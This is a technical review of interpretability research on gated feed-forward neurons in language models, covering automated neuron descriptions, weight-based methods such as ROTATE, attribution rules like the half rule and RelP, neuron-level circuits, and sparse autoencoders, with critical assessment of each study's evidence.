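The excerpts came from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Choi and colleagues began every excerpt, including the web text, with a standard 30-token chat preamble, and each was at most 95 tokens long with the preamble included. They ranked excerpts by the most extreme activation on any token. They divided the collection into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for final tests.

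For each side of a neuron, the explainer received 10 to 20 excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and usually one worked example. Choi and colleagues sampled many descriptions and kept the one with the highest score. This helped a lot because the samples varied widely. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, and the best description named the word fragment *ab*, as in *stab* and *LAB*. Adding more worked examples or instructions to reason step by step lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the descriptions less varied.

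Scoring dozens of candidates per neuron with a large simulator would have taken too much compute, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly, as whole numbers from 0 to 10. They did not yet have accurate descriptions to train it on, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to find the best description for each side of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those. A description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over 25 excerpts that the explainer had not seen, 20 with the strongest activations and 5 chosen at random. The random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad.

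The last stage was distillation, which means training a model on the best model-generated outputs. Choi and colleagues generated 50 descriptions per neuron side with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model, and fine-tuned the same model on the best ones. The fine-tuned version scored as well with 50 samples as the original would with about 150. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, and the Llama model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They still used GPT-4o-mini for the published database because it was faster for them to run.

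The comparison with people also used the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini rather than the 8B model. Four people tried the task. The one with the highest scores, who was one of the paper's authors, described one side of each of 100 random neurons and could check draft descriptions against the simulator and revise them.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automated one scored higher |
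|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned 8B model | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because Choi and colleagues had trained the first simulator on machine-written descriptions of the same kind. The automated system also chose from 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, while the annotator wrote three on average. The result shows that the system can match a careful person on this measure, but it is weak evidence that the system's descriptions are better.

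The automated system is cheaper than human annotation. The annotator took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace would need about 55,000 hours to cover both sides of every neuron. The automated system produced the full database for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose. In some layers the scores formed two separate groups, so some neurons there are much easier to describe than others.

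### ROTATE

Descriptions based on peak activations depend on which texts the researchers ran through the model. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, starts from the weights instead. It splits one of a neuron's weight vectors into directions, which they call vocabulary channels, that each correspond to a small group of tokens.

Multiplying a vector by the matrix that produces next-token scores gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. For a random direction, these scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a direction that stands for one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near the average. Kurtosis measures this. For scores z with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is

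Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 50 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens had the same high score and all the others had 0, the kurtosis would be about 5,100.

For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a direction v, with token scores z, that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favors high kurtosis, the second, a cosine term, keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. The method produces v by reflecting w, which preserves its length. Since a reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, only the cosine term keeps a channel close to its neuron.

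After each search, ROTATE hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again, so that it doesn't keep finding the same direction. After 50 rounds, the channels together reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95. In layer 18 of Gemma, four runs with different random starting points produced very similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

The evidence that high kurtosis indicates a single concept comes partly from "concept vectors", which earlier researchers identified in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. But these vectors were already known for clear patterns in their token scores, and kurtosis measures something close to this.

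Avrahamy and colleagues also checked that channels do more than reorder a neuron's top tokens. In 20 neurons, the median rank of a channel's top tokens in the whole gate vector's scores was 122,302 out of 256,000. They conclude that channels reveal tokens the usual method misses. But random tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so this result does not show that the channels' tokens are related to the neuron. Showing that requires tests on the neuron itself.

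### Testing the channels

The main tests used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To test what a neuron reads, Avrahamy and colleagues split its gate vector. They chose this vector on the grounds that the gate's activation is mostly positive, which is true when the neuron activates most strongly but not on typical tokens, where most gates are closed. The tests therefore show what opens the gate, but the sign of the neuron's activation also depends on the linear vector.

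In one test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit. In the other test, a language model was given a text with a strong activation and had to pick the matching channel's description from five, four of them for other neurons.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
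|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed: ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Better of two SAE baselines | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Correct matches: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Better of two SAE baselines | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Random baseline | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every comparison, but the first test is lenient. At the significance level used, a description unrelated to the neuron should pass about 5% of the time, but the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time. The SAE baselines were also at a disadvantage because their features came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose a neuron's weights.

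Avrahamy and colleagues then removed single channels from the gate vector w, replacing it with w − (w · v)v for a channel v of length 1. They took each neuron's 1,000 strongest activations and assigned each text to the channel whose dot product with the input was largest. Removing that channel reduced the activation to nearly zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. A large effect is partly expected, because a channel with a large dot product with the input tends to contribute a lot to the gate value. The result is still informative because a single channel accounts for nearly all of an activation.

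To test the output vector, the researchers inserted it into the model in place of a token's vector, after a few examples of words being repeated, and counted the words the model produced. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with large variation between cases. The channels in an output vector therefore seem separable. But the researchers multiplied the vector by as much as 400 to make the model treat it as a word, which is far from what a neuron does in ordinary text.

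### The head-to-head comparison

To describe a whole neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues combine the first 25 channels of the gate vector with channels from the first 25 of the linear vector. They divide the linear channels by whether the extreme token scores are mostly high or mostly low, and write one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. This is the only method in this section that uses the gate and linear vectors for different purposes. Finding the channels requires no text, but writing the descriptions does, because they give the explainer each channel's tokens and up to five activating excerpts.

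The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold advantage in head-to-head comparisons. These comparisons covered only Llama, with 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22, while the channel tests covered both models. Given a text that strongly activated the neuron, Gemini-3-Flash chose the better of two descriptions. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed.

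ROTATE beat Transluce's descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation. The other baseline combined top-activating texts with the token scores of the unsplit gate and linear vectors. It nearly tied with ROTATE on the 100 texts with the highest activations from the same source.

The judge's instructions favour long descriptions, because a description should win if at least one of its themes fits the text, and its other themes should not count against it. ROTATE's descriptions are about 50 words long and often list many themes, while Transluce's are usually a short phrase. For one neuron in layer 12, the ROTATE description listed the word *the*, workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, login, geography and several other themes. It won on a text about a cruise ship in which the marked word was *the*. Three human annotators agreed well with the judge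 on a sample of 50 comparisons, but they followed the same rule.

ROTATE probably describes more of what activates a neuron than a method that uses only peak activations, but the comparison hardly penalises false themes, so it does not show that ROTATE's descriptions are two or three times more accurate. ROTATE also misses anything that does not correspond to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues give the example of neurons that adjust the model's confidence without favouring any word.

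### Several descriptions for one neuron

A neuron that responds to unrelated concepts is hard to describe in one phrase, even on one side. Two methods give each neuron several descriptions.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts whose average activation is in a neuron's top 1%, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had described as possibly monosemantic, the clusters included ones about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

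PRISM explicitly uses only positive activations. Selecting excerpts by their average activation causes a further problem in gated models. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one word and −5 on another, the two cancel in the average, and the excerpt may not be selected. In GPT-2, activations barely go below zero, so little cancels.

PRISM scores a description by comparing how strongly the neuron activates on texts written to match the description and on unrelated texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

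| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| descriptions from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 | – |
| descriptions from other neurons, average | 0.52 | – |

On GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions from other neurons scored 0.65, about the same as a single description written for the neuron being tested. A large part of PRISM's lead over earlier methods could therefore come from having five attempts. Its average description for Llama was barely better than chance. Ignoring negative activations may have contributed to the Llama result, but GPT-2 XL and Llama differ in too many ways for the table to show whether it did.

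*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the descriptions instead of the texts. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the top-activating excerpts and splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o then revises one description per group for up to five rounds, using a simulator's scores as feedback. Liu and colleagues ran this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers.

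NeuronScope found 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Revision raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The numerical comparison is with the same system without revision, so it shows that feedback helps but not that NeuronScope outscores other methods. NeuronScope does not treat the gate or the activation's sign separately. It defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts with large activation values, which excludes texts where the activation is strongly negative.

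The number of descriptions is a poor measure of how many concepts a neuron responds to. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's method produced a single description about the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Auburn, often near a mention of a university. Liu and colleagues gave the same neuron three descriptions, which covered the token *Rolla*, towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town, so these are broader and narrower versions of the same idea. The final descriptions can also omit a theme that appeared in the initial explanations. For another neuron, one of the three initial explanations was about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentioned it, and two of the six were about the symbol that begins a comment in Python.

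### What a high score establishes

A high simulation score means that the description helps predict where a neuron activates, at least on the kind of text used in the test. Researchers can therefore use descriptions to search hundreds of thousands of neurons for those related to medicine, for example, and then check the candidates directly.

Even with a good score of 0.61, the predictions account for only about 37% of the variation in activations (0.61 squared). The score also depends heavily on the simulator, as the same Transluce descriptions scored 0.61 with one and 0.38 with the other. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same simulator, neurons and test texts.

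The choice of test texts limits what the score can detect. With 20 peak excerpts and only 5 random ones, a description that is too broad often doesn't lower the score. Suppose the description covers a topic that appears in 1% of texts, but the neuron responds to only a small part of that topic. There is only about a 5% chance that any of the 5 random texts is about the topic. Choi and colleagues report related problems from using their own descriptions, such as "bible" neurons that were active on texts with nothing biblical in them. They also found that the neurons most responsible for a model's behaviour often had activations well below their peaks, and the descriptions may not cover those lower activations.

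For gated models, the tests also lack texts on which the neuron's activation has the opposite sign. Transluce's test for the positive side includes excerpts with strongly negative activations only by chance. A description such as "places on the US coasts" could therefore score well on both sides of the coastal neuron, even though the neuron's activation is positive for one coast and negative for the other.

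Including both signs in one test would help but not fully solve the problem. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on one rare concept, −5 on another that is equally rare, and 0 everywhere else. A simulator that predicts the first concept perfectly and outputs 0 everywhere else would still reach a correlation of about 0.71. Reporting a separate score for each sign would show that the simulator misses the second concept.

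Even two accurate descriptions would not cover everything a gated neuron does, because they merge the sign cases that GLUScope lists separately. In OLMo-7B, the activations that most clearly link the *again* neuron to its word are well below the neuron's positive peak, so an explainer given only the peak activations cannot find them.

A high score also does not show how the neuron affects the model's output. Simulation tests whether a description predicts activations, and a neuron can activate reliably on a topic while barely affecting what the model writes about it. Testing the effect requires an intervention, such as setting the activation to zero on the relevant texts and measuring how the predictions change.

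## Tracing credit through the product of two branches

Setting activations to zero one at a time is an expensive way to find the neurons behind an output. Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons each have a separate activation at every token, so a six-token sentence would need more than 2.7 million runs. Attribution methods instead estimate all the effects together from gradients, which a single backward pass through the model supplies. The simplest score for any quantity inside the model is

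score = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the quantity changes slightly. If the output depends linearly on the quantity, the score equals the amount the output would fall if the quantity were set to zero. This reasoning fails for a gated neuron because the neuron multiplies two functions of the same input.

### Why a product counts twice

A SwiGLU neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has an activation of about 5.72. The gradient with respect to u is SiLU(3), or 2.86, so the linear value's score is 2 × 2.86 = 5.72. The gradient with respect to g is 2 times the slope of SiLU at 3, or 2.18, so the gate value's score is 3 × 2.18 = 6.53. The two scores sum to about 12.2, more than twice the activation they should add up to.

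Most of the excess arises because setting either value to zero removes the whole activation, so each branch gets full credit for it. The rest comes from SiLU's curvature, since raising g also raises σ(g), which adds to the gate's score.

Freezing the sigmoid removes the second part. The forward computation stays the same, but the backward pass treats σ(3) = 0.953 as a constant, as if the neuron computed 0.953 × g × u. Each score is then 5.72. The half rule halves both scores to 2.86, so they add up to the neuron's output of 5.72. In GEGLU, the frozen factor is Φ(g).

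Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the factor of two holds for a whole layer. With the sigmoids frozen, doubling the layer's input quadruples its output, so by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, input times gradient equals exactly twice the output. Without the half rule, credit doubles at each gated layer on a path, so a path through ten such layers would receive 1,024 times its proper score.

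Freezing the sigmoid also changes what the score measures. Because σ(g) is the average slope of SiLU between 0 and g, the frozen gradient describes the effect of moving g to zero, while the true gradient describes the effect of a small change in g. The two can differ in sign. At g = −3 and u = 2, a small increase in g makes the activation more negative, but moving g to zero raises it from −0.28 to 0. The frozen gradient therefore better estimates the effect of removing something.

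### Other ways to divide the credit

Several methods divide credit for the same activation differently. The table shows their results for the neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 (differences of 0.01 are due to rounding).

| Method | Gate | Linear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation × gradient | 6.53 | 5.72 | 12.24 |
| the same with the sigmoid frozen | 5.72 | 5.72 | 11.43 |
| half rule | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
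| integrated gradients from zero | 3.13 | 2.58 | 5.72 |
| Shapley value from zero | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| all to the linear branch | 0 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| in proportion to size | 3.36 | 2.35 | 5.72 |

Integrated gradients moves g and u together from zero to their final values and averages the gradient along the way. The gate g gets slightly more than half of the credit because it also increases the sigmoid. If the sigmoid were held constant, g and u would get equal credit.

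The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change a branch causes when the branches are switched on in every possible order. From a baseline of zero, the first branch changes nothing and the second produces the whole activation. Each branch comes second in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. The half rule agrees exactly with this result, even though SiLU is curved.

The agreement depends on the baseline. Suppose a comparison sentence changes only the linear value, from 2 to −2, while g stays at 3. This changes the activation by 11.43. The half rule multiplies the change of 4 by a halved gradient of 1.43, giving 5.72, half the true effect. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, computed between these two sentences, both give 11.43. In comparisons between paired sentences, the half rule can therefore undercount an influence that reaches only one branch, and the error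 compounds over several layers.

An equal split also hides which branch supplied the content and which supplied the condition. The conditional enrichment neuron described earlier reads "a verb is likely" through its gate and *review* through its linear vector, and then writes *review*. At g = 3 and u = 2, both inputs score 2.86. If g falls to 0.5, both score 0.31, although the evidence for *review* has not changed. If u becomes −2, both scores turn negative, although only u changed sign. The equal scores don't show that the linear value determines what the neuron writes, while the gate mostly determines how much. Reporting the two halves separately would preserve this distinction.

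*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite choice, a "signal-take-all" rule that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. If this rule were applied to SwiGLU with the linear branch as the signal, the explanation would omit whatever opened the gate. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), which uses a gated network on brain scans, objects to this kind of rule because both branches contribute. It instead divides credit in proportion to their absolute values. That works badly for SwiGLU because the scale of the linear value is arbitrary. Doubling the linear vector and halving the output vector would not change what the neuron does, but it would cut the gate's share from 59% to 42%, whereas an equal split would stay the same.

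Every rule in the last five rows of the table conserves credit, so conservation is no reason to prefer one over another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the wider family of propagation rules conserves the total by construction but can still give credit to an input that has no effect. Another option is to leave the product whole, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does when it writes a gated neuron's score as SiLU(g) × u × the dot product of the output vector with a target direction. Tracing credit further back still requires some rule for the two branches.

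### RelP

The half rule is one of several in RelP, short for relevance patching, which estimates the results of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two versions of a sentence, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching approximates this without the extra runs, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. Their rules for transformers amount to small changes to the backward pass:

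- RMSNorm, the normalisation step, divides by a frozen number.
- SiLU and GELU become multiplication by a frozen factor, as above.
- Attention layers combine tokens with frozen attention weights.
- Products of two branches pass back half the gradient to each.

The last rule is older than RelP. *MambaLRP* (2024) applied it to the gates of Mamba, a different kind of language model.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with *Anna*. The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two people. For whole feed-forward outputs, these are the correlations with activation patching in six of the eight models:

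| Model | Gated | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | no | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in every row, but these results provide little evidence about the half rule. The largest gains are in GPT-2, which has no gates, so they must come from the frozen normalisation and activation function. Among the gated models, RelP's estimates were much worse in the largest one. The experiment also scored entire layers rather than neurons.

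The list of rules includes frozen attention, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. Freezing attention sends credit back only through the information that attention moves, and gives none to whatever determined the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists two methods that freeze attention and a third, AttnLRP, that also passes credit back through the attention weights. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), AttnLRP splits credit in half at the products inside attention, much as the half rule does in a gated neuron.

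### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers had mostly built circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. In Pythia-70M, an ungated model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

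Arora and colleagues argue that this gap arose because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output instead of the neurons' activations, and because most used integrated gradients to choose among those coordinates. They changed both choices when studying the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The behaviour was again subject-verb agreement, in four tasks with one sentence template each:

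| Task | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| simple | The parents | *are*, not *is* |
| within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | *like*, not *likes* |
| across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | *does*, not *do* |
| across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | *have*, not *has* |

Each task had 300 training pairs of sentences and 40 held-out test pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues scored every unit on the training pairs, kept the k highest-scoring units as the circuit, and varied k. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units.

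To test a circuit C, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation over a dataset and measured m, the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. With M for the full model and ∅ for a model with all units averaged,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

They also replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, left everything else unchanged, and used the same formula to compute what they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it is sufficient for the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, meaning the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it.

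With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs that scored similarly. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' privileged basis, which the layer's output lacks. The outputs' attribution scores were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the neurons' were spread more evenly through the model. The neurons' scores were also more extreme, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect.

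SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. RelP, applied here with frozen attention and the half rule, closed this gap. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 2.7 million neuron activations in a six-token sentence, achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. It slightly improved results for SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs but did not improve them for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

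These scores come from the original model with nothing frozen, so they also test the shortcuts used in the attribution. If freezing attention had caused RelP to miss neurons that affect attention and matter for agreement, averaging those neurons would have lowered faithfulness. However, the test replaces only neurons, so it shows that the 200 neurons are enough when all the attention layers run in full. Those layers probably carry much of the information about the subject's number to the verb.

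It is less clear that RelP is the better attribution method in general. Arora and colleagues call it the best performer on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, but its average error of 0.08 is the same as that of ordinary attribution patching along the model's connections. Its advantage may be specific to individual neurons.

### Unpaired sentences, connections and Gemma

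Matched pairs rarely exist outside benchmarks, so Arora and colleagues repeated the selection using only the original sentences. They multiplied each activation by its gradient, which amounts to a baseline of zero. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than layer outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, the half rule agrees with the Shapley value, so it is easier to justify here than with pairs.

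The connections between neurons are less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated how strongly each one affects each later one, then removed the weakest connections. RelP gave the best results when they blocked gradients through the feed-forward layers in between, so that each connection reflected only direct influence. Reaching just over 80% faithfulness still took about 100,000 connections, which is too many to read in a diagram, even one with few neurons.

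Arora and colleagues also tested two GEGLU models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, on the four agreement tasks. In both, neuron circuits were far smaller than layer-output circuits, again by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model. The neuron circuits were competitive with SAE circuits, although for the 2B model the researchers say only that neurons approach SAE performance. In the 2B model, SAEs with 65,000 features gave circuits of about the same size as those from SAEs with 16,000.

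### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the second half of the paper, Arora and colleagues looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", following a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced the same kind of question with cross-layer transcoders. To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

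For each question, they kept the neurons whose unpaired RelP score was at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions, from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in another model.

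Thirteen of the circuit's 23 neurons, including the most important one in the "say a capital" group, contribute through negative activations. A method limited to positive activations would have missed them.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the group carries information about which state is meant, although choosing the factor separately allowed several chances to find an effect for each group. Steering random groups of the same size equally strongly would show how specific the effects are.

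They then varied the activation of that most important neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from *Austin* to *Texas*. The neuron therefore has a strong and consistent influence on the second step of the reasoning, at least for questions worded this way.

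### Objections to the comparison

In each agreement task, every sentence has the same structure, with the subject in the same position, and the test sentences come from the same template as the training ones. A circuit tied to particular positions can therefore succeed on these tasks without working on ordinary text. Removing the pairs does not solve this problem, because the unpaired sentences still follow the templates.

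Averaging also makes circuits look smaller than they would be if they had to continue the sentence on their own. A neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has about the same activation on every sentence in a task. Replacing its activation with the average preserves that signal, so the circuit needs only the neurons that distinguish singular from plural. Arora and colleagues repeated the unpaired experiment with zeros in place of averages and got the same ranking of methods, so the ranking does not depend on averaging, although the figure of 200 neurons may.

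The SAEs in the comparison come from Llama Scope, a 2024 collection of SAEs for Llama, and have eight times as many features as the vectors they reconstruct have coordinates. Better-trained SAEs might give smaller circuits. However, the comparison also favours SAEs in one way, because Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include error terms, each of which restores whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct and counts as a single unit. The agreement tests also left out transcoders, the basis of the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoders with neurons directly.

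A small circuit can also be hard to understand. Of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit, 234 are outside the six groups. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case studies because these appeared in every dataset at many positions. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read but doesn't explain what those neurons do. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

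In the agreement circuits, the automatic descriptions often miss the relevant property. One neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic descriptions mention the word *podem*, Portuguese for "they can", and "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues had to read the examples themselves to recognise the neuron's connection to plurals.

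Their experiment on addition shows the same problem more sharply. They traced 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, looked for neurons whose attribution scores depend on the last digit of the answer, and found at least one for every digit. For example, 99% of the time, a neuron in layer 28 scored higher on a random sum ending in 7 than on a random sum ending in another digit. Searching for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 gave results close to chance, so the last-digit results were not just coincidences. Yet that neuron's automatically generated description is about years in texts on US presidents, with 2017 and 1797 as examples. Both years end in 7, but a reader would probably notice the presidents first.

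## Sparse dictionaries trained on gated layers

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that some neurons are hard to label because they respond to unrelated inputs, such as texts about US presidents and sums ending in 7. Each of an SAE's features, also called latents, has a direction, and these directions together form the SAE's dictionary. Training an SAE on a gated layer requires choosing which vector it should reconstruct and how to handle neurons whose negative activations matter as much as their positive ones.

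### Two places to attach an SAE

Let a be the vector of a layer's neuron activations and aW₂ the layer's output. An SAE can rebuild either one. Writing v for the vector it rebuilds, an ordinary SAE computes

f = ReLU(vE + b)

v̂ = fD + c

The encoder E takes the vector v as input, f holds the latents' activations, each row of D is one latent's direction, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error between v and v̂ while keeping most entries of f at zero, either by penalising the sum of all its entries or by setting all but the k largest to zero.

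If the SAE reconstructs the hidden activations, each latent's direction is a list of signed weights on neurons. A researcher can see which neurons make up the latent, and can multiply the direction by W₂ to find what it adds to the residual stream. One drawback is that the hidden vector is larger than the layer's output, with 14,336 entries rather than 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that the squared error depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activation, so the same relative error counts four times as much on a neuron whose activations are twice as large.

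The layer's output does not depend on that scale, but the neurons' individual activations cannot be recovered from the output alone. In Llama, the activations can change in at least 10,240 independent directions without changing the output. For example, if two neurons have the same output vector and activations of 3 and −3, their contributions cancel.

The hidden activations and the layer's output are both computed after the multiplication, so neither keeps the gate value itself. The hidden activations still preserve the sign of each neuron's product, while the output preserves only the sum of the neurons' contributions.

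The gate in a "gated SAE" is part of the SAE, not the model it is trained on, so researchers can train one on models that have no gated layers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated SAEs in 2024 because the penalty on f makes active latents smaller than they should be. The encoder computes separately whether a latent is on and how large it is, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline a version in which both computations depend on the same dot product. Each latent in that version therefore has one reading direction, whereas a SwiGLU neuron has two.

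### Why a two-sided neuron needs two latents

Suppose a gated neuron has an activation of 5 on one topic, −5 on another and 0 everywhere else. It adds its output vector five times over on the first topic and subtracts it five times over on the second. An ordinary latent cannot be negative, so it can only add its direction. Representing the neuron takes one latent pointing along the output vector and another pointing the opposite way:

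a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

The same is true for an SAE on the hidden activations. One latent could cover the whole range if the offset c supplied a constant −5, but the latent would then have to equal 5 on every token where the neuron is inactive. It would almost always be active, which the sparsity constraint discourages.

The two latents are never active together, so using both enlarges the dictionary without increasing the number of latents active per token. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposed pairs, signed latents can reduce an SAE's size from H latents to H(1 − p/2). They checked this on artificial data with 128 directions, each of which could be positive or negative. A gated SAE had a mean squared error of 0.0130 with 128 latents and 0.00996 with 256. An SAE with 128 signed latents matched the lower error.

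A single signed latent takes less space than two separate latents, but it isn't necessarily easier to understand. The Gemma neuron described earlier activates positively on minus signs and opposites and negatively on texts about delay. One signed latent that did the same would be as ambiguous as the neuron, while two latents would give each of these its own description. Splitting a neuron by sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, likewise uses more units to get clearer descriptions.

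### Standard SAE suites

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained the public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that Arora and colleagues later compared with neurons in their circuits. The suite has 256 dictionaries, covering four positions in each of 32 layers, in sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Three of the positions are the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, and the dictionaries for the fourth are transcoders. None of the dictionaries reconstructs the hidden activations of the feed-forward layers.

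He and colleagues train on text from SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and papers, cut into documents of at most 1,024 tokens. The objective is reconstruction error alone, and they enforce sparsity by keeping only the K largest latents after a ReLU. Before ranking the latents, they multiply each one's activation by the length of its direction, because the size of a latent's contribution depends on both, as a neuron's does. They gradually lower the number of active latents to K during the first 10% of training. After training, they replace the fixed K with a threshold, so that the number of active latents varies between tokens but averages K. They compare the result with ordinary SAEs on sparsity, reconstruction and the effect on the language model's loss.

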